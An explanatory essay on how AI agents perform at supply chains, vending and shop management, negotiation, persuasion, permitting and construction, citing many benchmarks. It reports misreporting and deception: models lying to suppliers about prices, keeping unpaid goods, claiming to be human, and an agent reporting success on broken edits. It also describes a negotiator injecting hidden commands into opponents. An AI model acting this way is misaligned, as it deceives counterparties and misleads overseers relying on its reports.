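The factory brews 68 kegs in one week and none in the next, although customers want a steady 8. Economists and managers call this growth in the swings the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes human players who panic, hoard and overreact. In this example, the swings arise even though nobody panics and each player follows a rule that looks sensible from its own position. Delays make the swings worse, because players often forget beer already on its way and order it again.

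According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that letting players see each other's stock reduced the bullwhip effect but didn't eliminate it.

### Language models in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language models and compared their costs with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in total. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. With no extra help, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small openly available model, had costs 77% lower.

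Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times. The table's last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average cost, so a higher figure means less consistent results.

| Players | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
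| Qwen-3 4B trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

If GPT-5 mini's average is 33% below the students', the students averaged about 5,900. Its worst run was therefore much worse than a typical student group's, even though customers ordered the same amounts every time.

Students are also a weak baseline, because people tend to play the game badly. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as badly as students. A simple ordering rule would be a harder test, and one of their experiments, which fixed customer demand at 4 kegs a week, allows a rough comparison. If the chain starts in balance, a player who just passes on each order they receive will order 4 kegs every week. The language models' orders still varied from run to run, and the variation grew towards the factory.

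Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this. Long and colleagues had a model answer 100 times for each order and used its most common answer, but the orders were no steadier. They conclude that the models lack a stable way of managing stock. Like people, the models overreact to backlogs and neglect beer already on its way.

Telling every player what customers had ordered that week cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped older models but made the more advanced ones do worse than with that week's figure alone.

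The spending limit worked by stopping panic buying. Long and colleagues set it at twice the total customer demand, which a real company would have to estimate in advance. Training worked even better than the limit. They trained one copy of Qwen-3 4B on simulated games in all four positions, which made it more likely to place orders that had led to lower costs. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a problem for real supply chains, where a wholesaler and a factory usually belong to different companies and may not want to share cost data.

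These results don't fit neatly with a single scale of ability. Qwen-3 4B has only about 4 billion parameters, and few people would expect it to beat GPT-5 mini on general ability, yet it ran the chain at less than half the cost. Three models are too few to settle the question, but the large gain from practising the game itself is what Reed's account of piecemeal learning would predict.

### A simple rule against five newer models

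*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include a simple rule. One AI agent runs 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chooses from 1,372 products, sets prices and orders stock for a shared warehouse, where goods arrive three days later. Each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan, and products expire after 30 or 90 days.

The competing program sets its stock targets with the newsvendor rule, using the last 30 days of sales. It restocks weekly, allows for goods in transit and adjusts prices by small trials.

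| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Simple rules | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

All five models made money in every run. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in all three of its runs, and the other four models lost to them in all twelve of theirs.

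Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and had the smallest pricing errors, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days. Low waste can be a bad sign because, under the newsvendor rule, a good manager orders enough to have some leftovers when a lost sale costs more than a leftover.

The rules had an advantage because the people who wrote them also built the simulator and knew which costs mattered. A language model could write a similar program to place the daily orders, much as Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one to plug in a charger. AutoVend's 18 tools cover ordering, restocking, queries and notes, but none lets a model hand the business over to such a program. The comparison is therefore better evidence about models that make each decision themselves than about the substitution version of the single-axis claim. The simulator's demand comes from the sales records of 99 real machines,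 but Shi and colleagues chose the customers' price sensitivity themselves and didn't check it against data.

Some of the losses came from poor reasoning about stock. In one run, Kimi K3 saw 4,701 units in the warehouse and tried to restock seven sites, but the simulator rejected all 49 of its requests because the products it requested had run out. In another, it ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when it already had 2,158 in storage. DeepSeek paid for a visit to add four items to a machine.

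GLM-5.3-Flash had a different problem, repeating a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163 it made four requests for more of a product than the warehouse held, then identified and corrected the error. Five days later it made the same four requests again.

### A year of small decisions

Running a business requires remembering orders and plans for months. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tested this by having models run a simulated vending machine. Every model failed in some runs because it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. The failures had no clear link to when the model's context window filled up.

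In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine and took this for a system failure. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed executives about an imminent collapse and announced that it had closed the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the task harder. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. It finds suppliers on the internet and orders by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries come late, trusted firms go out of business and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs ends the run if the model fails to pay the vending machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

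GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the cheaper GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, and the two are almost level after model fees per run of $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol. The best models no longer break down partway through the year. They use their tools at a steady rate throughout and find good prices by haggling or switching suppliers.

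Scores have risen quickly. The record has grown by about $822 a month, and the best Grok model went from $35 to $10,537 in four releases. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5's $11,182, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. The figure does not come from people running the machine for a year. If the estimate is right, even the best models keep the business going but do not run it well.

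Many earlier models chose suppliers poorly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which paid a supplier before settling the order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. GPT-5.1 also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

Some newer models get better terms by lying. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Both tactics raise the score, but a real supplier might find out and stop delivering, and a one-year simulation leaves little time for that to affect the result. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since Astra achieved one and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

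### Shops with real customers

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The stock decisions were simple because the instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, already included a suggested stock level of about 30 of each product.

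Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two sellers of a Dutch speciality that an employee had asked for. But the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For a while, it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

The shop did much better in its second phase, when Anthropic moved it to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave it better tools and opened sites in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder reports that customers could still manipulate the AI and that it still made legal errors. Because Anthropic changed the tools as well as the model, the improvement isn't clear evidence that general ability carries over to shopkeeping.

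Customers who set out to cause trouble did far more damage. In December 2025, Anthropic's red team, whose job is to find weaknesses, set up a kiosk with journalists at the Wall Street Journal. One agent ran it and another acted as chief executive. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business, even though the second agent was managing the first.

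A model with the correct cost of a tungsten cube can still agree to sell it for less when a customer keeps asking, so these losses have little to do with forecasting or arithmetic. Better reasoning might help the model detect the manipulation, but a minimum price set in the till would be simpler and more reliable, like the spending limit in the beer game.

Finding customers is harder still. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent and run real businesses on the web. All 15 businesses listed there show losses, from $18 to $503, and together they made 12 sales. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so these early losses don't prove that the ideas were bad. However, ten of the 15 had made no sales. A simulator supplies people who already want to buy, which real founders lack.

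The physical work in these shops supports the substitution version on a small scale. By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that an agent could pay its staff to restock them. Hiring people for this work was easy because the staff had agreed in advance to do it and the suppliers had the snacks.

### When there aren't enough transformers

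A battery factory can't assume that its suppliers have the goods it needs. Suppose that manufacturers can build 100 large transformers this year and buyers want 130. Then 30 orders will go unfilled, however well the buyers plan. A good planner can still get a transformer by ordering earlier, paying more, buying a used one or accepting a different model, but most of these steps only pass the shortage to another buyer. A design that needs no transformer would reduce the shortage, so cognitive work can help a little even here.

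Planners can also cancel out each other's efforts. If the manufacturers fill the same share of every order, each buyer gets 77% of what it asked for. A buyer that needs 10 transformers can ask for 13 and receive 10. But if every buyer does this, total orders rise to 169, the manufacturers fill only 59% of each order, and each buyer receives 7.7, the same as if they had all asked for 10.

Long and colleagues list this response to rationing among the known causes of the bullwhip effect. Giving every buyer the same excellent AI model wouldn't stop buyers from inflating their orders, and might help them all discover the tactic at once. The manufacturers would then see orders for 169 transformers when customers need 130. A manufacturer that believes the orders may build too much capacity, and one that has seen inflated orders before may delay a new plant that its customers need.

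## Bargaining and permits

A manufacturer with a transformer to sell still has to agree on terms with the battery factory. Negotiation researchers start from each side's walk-away price, also called its reservation price, which is the lowest price worth accepting for the seller and the highest worth paying for the buyer. Past that point, each side does better with its next best option, such as another customer for the seller or a used transformer for the buyer.

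### The range between two walk-away prices

Suppose the seller needs at least 80 (in thousands of dollars) and the buyer will pay up to 100. Any price *p* in between leaves both better off:

seller's gain = *p* − 80

buyer's gain = 100 − *p*

The seller's and buyer's gains always add up to 20. At a price of 95, the seller gains 15 and the buyer 5. A skilled negotiator can move the price between 80 and 100, but any extra gain for one side comes from the other.

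If the seller needs at least 105 and the buyer will pay at most 100, no price works, and skill at dividing the gain is useless because there is no gain. A skilled negotiator can still look for other terms to trade. For example, delivery in a quiet season might save the seller 10 and cost the buyer 3. The seller would then accept 95 and the buyer would pay up to 97, leaving a gain of 2 to divide.

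A buyer can also strengthen its position before the talks start. If it finds a second supplier who will sell at 90, it has no reason to pay the first one more than 90. Finding the second supplier is a cognitive task that AI systems can already do well, but it helps only if that supplier really has a transformer.

Closing a deal isn't always a success, since a bad negotiator may agree to a price beyond its own limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, therefore included cases in which the two walk-away prices don't overlap and the right move is to leave. They ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each, against a simulated opponent whose limits and behaviour they controlled. Where a deal was possible, they measured performance as a product:

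share of the possible gain won = share of possible deals closed × average share won in each closed deal

The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much they won. In an experiment in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 91.7% of possible deals as a seller, the lowest rate among the sellers, but won 72.6% of the gain in those deals, or about 67% overall. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and won 24.3% of the gain in the deals it closed.

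### Did the stronger model get better terms?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded second-hand goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees actually exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

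For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people who got worse deals didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

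Both models came from one developer, and the advantage was over a weaker opponent, so it may disappear once everybody upgrades.

A larger experiment had less clear-cut results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, conducted by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew more than the seller about customer demand, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three tiers of capability. Pairs from the strongest tier achieved 98.9% of the best possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier.

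Stronger models were better at creating gains and avoiding bad contracts, but how the two sides divided the gains depended more on which company had made the model. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Both sides were equally able, so the difference must come from how each model tends to play the two roles. The top Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other developers' top models, the worst result of the three.

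Within one developer's range, the stronger model won more. The split moved by roughly 17 percentage points when two models from different tiers swapped buyer and seller roles, and by 7 to 18 points when two developers' top models did. Some upgrades mattered much less. Against the same seller, GPT-5-mini won a 35.2% share as the buyer, and the stronger GPT-5.2 won 37.9%.

The agents' instructions had a far greater effect. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value it would lose with every round of delay, and this loss changes which offers are worth accepting. The size of the loss accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the value. A company could therefore change its share more by telling its agent to be patient than by paying for a better model. An order to bargain hard, by contrast, may change little except the agent's tone. In Project Deal, telling an agent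 to be aggressive made no statistically significant difference to prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions varied. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. Friendly agents reached agreement more often but won less in each deal. Dominant agents won more when they reached a deal.

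The agent that claimed the most value slipped hidden commands into its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions, and those opponents rated it among the worst to deal with. The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly and kept its plan hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than 93% of the field. The hidden commands wouldn't work on people and may not work on newer models, but preparation should help against any opponent.

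In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models information about their opponent's preferences. The models interpreted it early and accurately, but the informed side didn't reliably get better terms. The final agreements mostly followed the opening offers. Skill at interpreting an opponent's preferences therefore didn't reliably carry over to bargaining, even though both tasks consist entirely of text.

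Before bargaining, a buyer also has to choose whom to bargain with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for 100 customers ordered from 300 businesses. A customer gained only if the order met every requirement. When the software gave the agents the three best matches, some models came close to the ideal result. With ordinary search, going from three results to a hundred lowered customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. An agent with this habit would buy a transformer from the first supplier to reply. These models are about a year old or more, and their successors may search more thoroughly.

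In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained to maximise their own gain became better at bargaining but less honest. Training the buyer and seller together led to terms that favoured the seller and lowered their combined gain.

Together, these experiments support the correlation version of the single-axis claim for the joint value of a deal, but for each side's share they support it mainly among models from the same developer. The evidence on people is also mixed, with cognitive ability predicting negotiation results in only some studies. The practical gain from AI negotiators may come mostly from volume. Liang and Xu note that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, which it would not be worth paying people to negotiate one by one.

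### Debate champions, canvassers and officials

Besides negotiating prices, the factory often has to persuade people, for example to get a neighbour to drop an objection or a council to vote for a new road. AI systems are very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it for about 14 minutes by text chat with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and then rate it again.

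| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

The AI models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They still trailed by 4.1 points after coaching that included practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

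The AI models' advantage came largely from the quantity of text they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to human length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

The result also held with real money. After a chat about the charity Save the Children, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

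When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They caution that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested, and that everyone in the study had agreed to have the conversation.

Whether a change of opinion lasts matters less when a decision is made only once. If a council member changes her mind just before a vote, the vote stands even if she returns to her old view a month later. This is the best reason to think that persuasive AI could speed up permits.

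But getting a binding decision from an institution takes more than convincing someone who works there. A permit officer who likes the project can't approve it if its emissions exceed a legal limit. She may need a colleague's signature, and she has to give reasons that a court can check. Opponents can challenge her decision, and a new government can change the rules she applies. The people in the chats barely distinguished accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but her agency examines the evidence and can reject the application over a wrong emissions figure, even one that helped to persuade a neighbour.

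The permit officer has no walk-away price because she may not sell her consent. The applicant can offer quieter machines or cleaner exhaust, which may make an illegal project legal. This resembles finding other terms to trade, but the officer can't change the legal limit itself.

### A permit and a grid connection, step by step

Suppose the company building the battery factory needs 100 megawatts (MW) of power in Texas and wants its own gas turbines in case the grid connection comes late. Large new turbines can need a permit under the US Clean Air Act before construction starts, and a company that skips this step risks a dispute like the one over the turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The company would arrange the grid connection through the local utility and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid.

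| Step | Air permit for the turbines | Grid connection | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Equipment, fuel, expected emissions | Data on the site and its demand, plus a deposit | Drafting and money |
| Completeness check | Agency asks for whatever is missing | Utility and ERCOT check the data | Drafting, then staff time |
| Studies | Air measurements, a model of how the exhaust spreads | ERCOT studies many large users as a group | Law and weather for the measurements, a queue for the grid |
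| Public comment | Usually at least 30 days, sometimes a hearing | None for the connection itself, though a new transmission line needs its own approval | Law |
| Decision | Agency grants, refuses or adds conditions | ERCOT allots capacity and later approves switching on | Discretion |
| Appeal | Applicant or opponents go to a review board or court | Complaint to the state's utility commission | Law and the court's calendar |

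Better drafting helps most at the start. The Clean Air Act gives the agency one year to decide, but the year begins only when the application is complete. If each completeness check takes a month and each correction another month, an application that passes on the third attempt takes five months to get through this step, compared with one month for an application that passes the first time. An AI model that follows the rules and includes every attachment could save those four months.

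Knowing the rules can also shorten the studies. The Act requires a year of air measurements before the application, unless the state accepts a shorter period. An applicant who shows that a nearby monitoring station already has suitable data may avoid much of that year. Without such data, the applicant has to take the measurements, and writing the application faster in the meantime does not shorten the wait.

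At the agency, software could find missing documents, rerun the exhaust model and sort the public's letters. Even if all of this took only a day, the agency would still have to keep the comment period open for the rest of the month. Once the period closed, it could decide sooner than it otherwise would, if its officials were ready to sign.

Legislatures can also shorten legal steps that no applicant can speed up. A project that depends on a major federal decision needs an environmental impact statement, a longer form of review. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that the statements federal agencies completed from 2010 to 2018 had taken 4.5 years on average. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years, with extensions.

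### Cheap drafting for both sides

Objectors can use the same models as applicants. A resident who can't afford an environmental lawyer can now produce a detailed objection in an evening. Some of these objections will be right and will improve the permit. Answering objections also takes time. US agencies have to respond to significant comments, and a court can send a decision back if they don't.

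The persuasion experiments suggest how much longer the letters could become. Suppose 100 residents object and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each claim. Checking them all would take 200 hours at 12 claims per letter, and 617 hours at 37, the AI models' average in the chats. But if most of the letters repeat the same 50 points, a program can group them so that the reviewer checks each point only once, which takes about eight hours in total. The reviewer's workload therefore depends more on the number of new points than on the length of the letters.

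It's hard to predict which effect will be larger. An agency could help answer this by publishing the number of objections, the number of distinct points in them and the days from the end of the comment period to the decision, for the years before and after language models became common. It should count appeals separately, because one well-drafted appeal can delay a project more than a thousand letters would.

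Requests for grid capacity can multiply in the same way as transformer orders, but on a larger scale. A developer who isn't sure where it will build may apply in several places and drop all but one. By August 2026, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Their requests totalled over 474 gigawatts (GW), about five times the Texas grid's record demand. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

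Requiring money up front deters such requests better than paperwork does, especially once paperwork takes almost no effort. Most large users had to put up $50,000 per MW by 24 July to enter ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). For the battery factory, that is $5 million. Under draft rules, a company that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained. If those costs were $1 million, the factory would get back $800,000.

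### The Texas pause

Ten days after that deadline, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection. ERCOT halted the Batch Zero study the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Deposits due for Batch Zero |
| 3 August | Abbott orders the audit, and ERCOT halts the study and the approvals |
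| 7 August | ERCOT's deadline for classifying the projects passes |
| 21 September | Abbott also halts environmental permits for data centres |
| 3 November | Abbott loses the election to Gina Hinojosa |
| 16 November | The state's environmental agency is issuing permits again |
| 28 November | Still no public sign that the grid pause is over |
| 10 and 17 December | ERCOT's reports due, then a commission meeting to discuss them |

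The environmental pause lasted eight weeks. The grid pause had lasted almost 17 weeks by 28 November, when National Law Review reported that nobody had found a notice or order lifting it. News reports that Texas had ended its freeze were therefore only partly right, since a data centre could get its environmental permit but not a grid connection.

A very capable applicant could do little to shorten the wait. The audit asked more than 250 questions on topics such as water use, tax breaks and effects on the neighbourhood. A language model with the right files could have drafted the answers in an hour, but the developer would still have had to wait while ERCOT collected everyone else's. The audit also grew from an expected maximum of 300 projects in mid-August (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*) to 465 by 5 November, when ERCOT had answers from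 93% of them (KRWG, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

The battery factory would probably have been delayed too, although Abbott's order concerned data centres. Batch Zero covers large power users in general, so halting it also held up any factory waiting for the same study.

There were ways around the grid pause, and finding them is a cognitive task. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) pointed out two days after the order that projects generating all their own power on site might also have escaped it. A good planner might have moved the project to one of those counties or ordered turbines. The substitution version of the single-axis claim is most plausible here, because a cleverer route replaces a consent that nobody will give. But data centres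 needed an air permit to run turbines, and seven weeks later Abbott stopped those permits too. A planner could have foreseen that risk without being able to remove it.

Fast automated processing of permits was useful only as long as the people in charge wanted fast decisions. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits related to data centres were still going through, despite Abbott's order. The environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and required paper applications for its staff to review.

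The pause brought some benefit as well as delay. In September ERCOT sorted the requests and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 GW, from Batch Zero. It conditionally placed 204 projects with 66 GW in the top tier and another 158 with 128 GW in a second tier that needs further study. The shorter list could let the serious projects, including the battery factory, connect faster once the study resumes.

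Whether approvals resume soon depends on people outside the application process. Hinojosa promised during her campaign to keep them paused until the legislature passes new laws. In early December KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that state lawmakers had already filed several bills to restrict data centres. ERCOT had asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers about energy and water use, and six projects had agreed. One commissioner recommended agreeing as a way to look like a good neighbour before the legislature met.

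## Building on a construction site

A battery factory that has its permits and grid connection still has to be built. Robot arms in a laboratory work at the same table every day, and a person puts the objects back after a failed attempt. A building site changes daily as work progresses, the ground can change from firm gravel to soft clay within a few metres, and many loads weigh tonnes. Electricians can't pull cable through a wall until someone has built it, and plasterers can't close it until the electricians have finished. Mistakes also become harder to fix as work progresses. Moving an anchor bolt takes seconds on a drawing and minutes in an open mould, but once the concrete has set, a worker has to drill the bolt out.

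### One foundation from survey to cured concrete

Under each column of the factory's storage hall, a block of reinforced concrete called a footing spreads the load over the soil.

| Step | What happens | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Ground survey | A crew drills for samples, and a laboratory tests them | Movement, then waiting |
| Design | An engineer chooses the size, depth and steel | Judgement |
| Setting out | A surveyor marks the corners on the ground | Movement, some judgement |
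| Digging | An excavator removes the soil | Movement |
| Checking the bottom | An engineer decides whether the soil matches the samples | Judgement |
| Mould and steel | Carpenters build the sides, and steel fixers tie the bars | Movement |
| Inspection | An inspector checks the bars before concrete hides them | Waiting, then judgement |
| Pouring | A crew places the concrete, usually within about 90 minutes of mixing | Movement |
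| Curing | The concrete gains strength | Waiting |

The size follows from a simple rule:

area of footing = load ÷ pressure the soil can safely carry

Suppose a column carries 1,000 kilonewtons, the weight of about 100 tonnes, and the soil, judging by the samples, can carry 200 kilonewtons per square metre. The column needs a footing of 5 square metres, or a square with sides of 2.24 metres. If the excavator then uncovers clay that can carry only half as much, the area doubles and each side grows to 3.16 metres. With bars no more than 20 cm apart and 5 cm of concrete beyond them at each edge, the number of bars in each direction rises from 12 to 17. Each bar is also longer, so the total length of steel rises from 51 to 104 metres. A language model can redo these calculations in seconds, but only after someone has drilled or dug there and found the clay.

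Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction that depends on temperature. Engineers estimate its progress with a quantity called maturity, for which one common formula is:

maturity = sum over the days of (average temperature in °C + 10)

A concrete footing kept at 20 °C for a week accumulates 210 degree-days above −10 °C (30 × 7). At 5 °C it gains only 15 a day, so it needs two weeks to reach the same total. A good planner can shorten the wait by ordering faster-hardening cement, heating the mould or buying footings cast elsewhere, but each option costs money and the cement still has to react with water to harden.

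### Reading a drawing and changing one

The wider footing also makes the drawings wrong, since every bar count, length and total on them depends on its size. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can handle this kind of change, using real bridge and tunnel drawings and the designers' original files. Seven models had to answer questions about the drawings, rebuild printed pages as editable files, and adapt existing pages to new dimensions. The table shows three of the models.

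| Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one sheet answered correctly | 93.3% | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| Rebuilding a printed page (out of 100) | 91.2 | 59.8 | 81.3 |
| Lines in the right place and on the right layer (out of 100) | 59.9 | 40.8 | 63.2 |
| New values correct after a design change | 47.9% | 40.3% | 37.8% |

Layers group the lines in a drawing file by kind, so an engineer can select or hide all the reinforcement at once. A drawing with every line on the wrong layer prints correctly but is awkward to edit.

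Astra had the most trouble with design changes. In one task, a bar in an abutment cap (part of the support at the end of a bridge) grew from 3,430 to 5,042 mm. Astra found most of what the change affected and recalculated two bar counts correctly. But it drew the skewed cap as a rectangle, made another bar 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712, and left a fourth bar unchanged, so every total was wrong. Across all the design tasks, Astra removed 82% of the outdated values but wrote fewer than half of the new ones correctly. It would have scored 6 points higher by copying the old page unchanged.

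Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's skill at reading drawings predicts little about its skill at producing them, and DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in rebuilding pages is a good example. But across all the models tested, their results give a rank correlation of 0.82 between answering questions about single sheets and rebuilding pages, and 0.93 between answering questions and getting design changes right. With only seven models the sample is small, but this looks more like support for the correlation version of the single-axis claim. Even the highest-ranked models get most of the new values wrong.

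Finding conflicts between documents is another large part of the work. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in real project documents and asked four models to find them. With extra software for searching drawings, the best score for finding contradictions between drawings and written specifications was 71.8 out of 100. The best score for reviewing submittals, the documents in which a contractor shows what it intends to install, was only 23.1, largely because the models reported many problems that didn't exist. The models caught all the wrong drawing labels that could be identified from the text alone, but scored 5% when they had to visually follow a line from the label to the object.

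Three of the four authors work for Nomic, which makes the extra software. Each model attempted each task once, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier. Astra's results eight months later suggest that reading has improved a lot, though the two tests differ. Neither test covers finding pipes that run through beams, which engineers already do with software that compares shapes in a three-dimensional model.

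AI models are less reliable at editing a building model of this kind, in which every wall and door is a separate object linked to others. In *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026), the best score on 100 tasks was 50.2%, and some correct results came from faulty reasoning. *BIM-Edit* (2026) describes runs in which small errors in the links spoiled the geometry, although the AI agent reported success. A contractor who trusted the agent's report would find the mistake on site, when it costs most to fix.

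### Scheduling the pour

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) found that strong models scheduled tasks almost perfectly when the only constraint was their order, but failed when machine downtime, bans on overlapping tasks and time windows interacted.

A single pour shows why the combination is hard. Suppose the steel is ready on day 8, the inspector comes on days 9 and 13, an inspection stays valid for two days, and the concrete pump is busy until the end of day 11. The crew could pour on day 9 if only the inspector mattered, or on day 12 if only the pump did. With both restrictions, the crew has to wait until day 13, because the day 9 inspection expires before the pump is free.

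Newer models still have trouble when a problem is reworded. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems in different words and found that they did not reliably treat equivalent descriptions alike. A model can avoid some of this trouble by writing the constraints for a conventional scheduling program, which searches systematically for a valid plan. But the model still has to translate the site manager's description correctly, and that description changes whenever it rains or a lorry is late. *CONSTRUCTA* (2025), on scheduling the construction of chip factories, gives this need for constant updates as a reason fixed rules fail.

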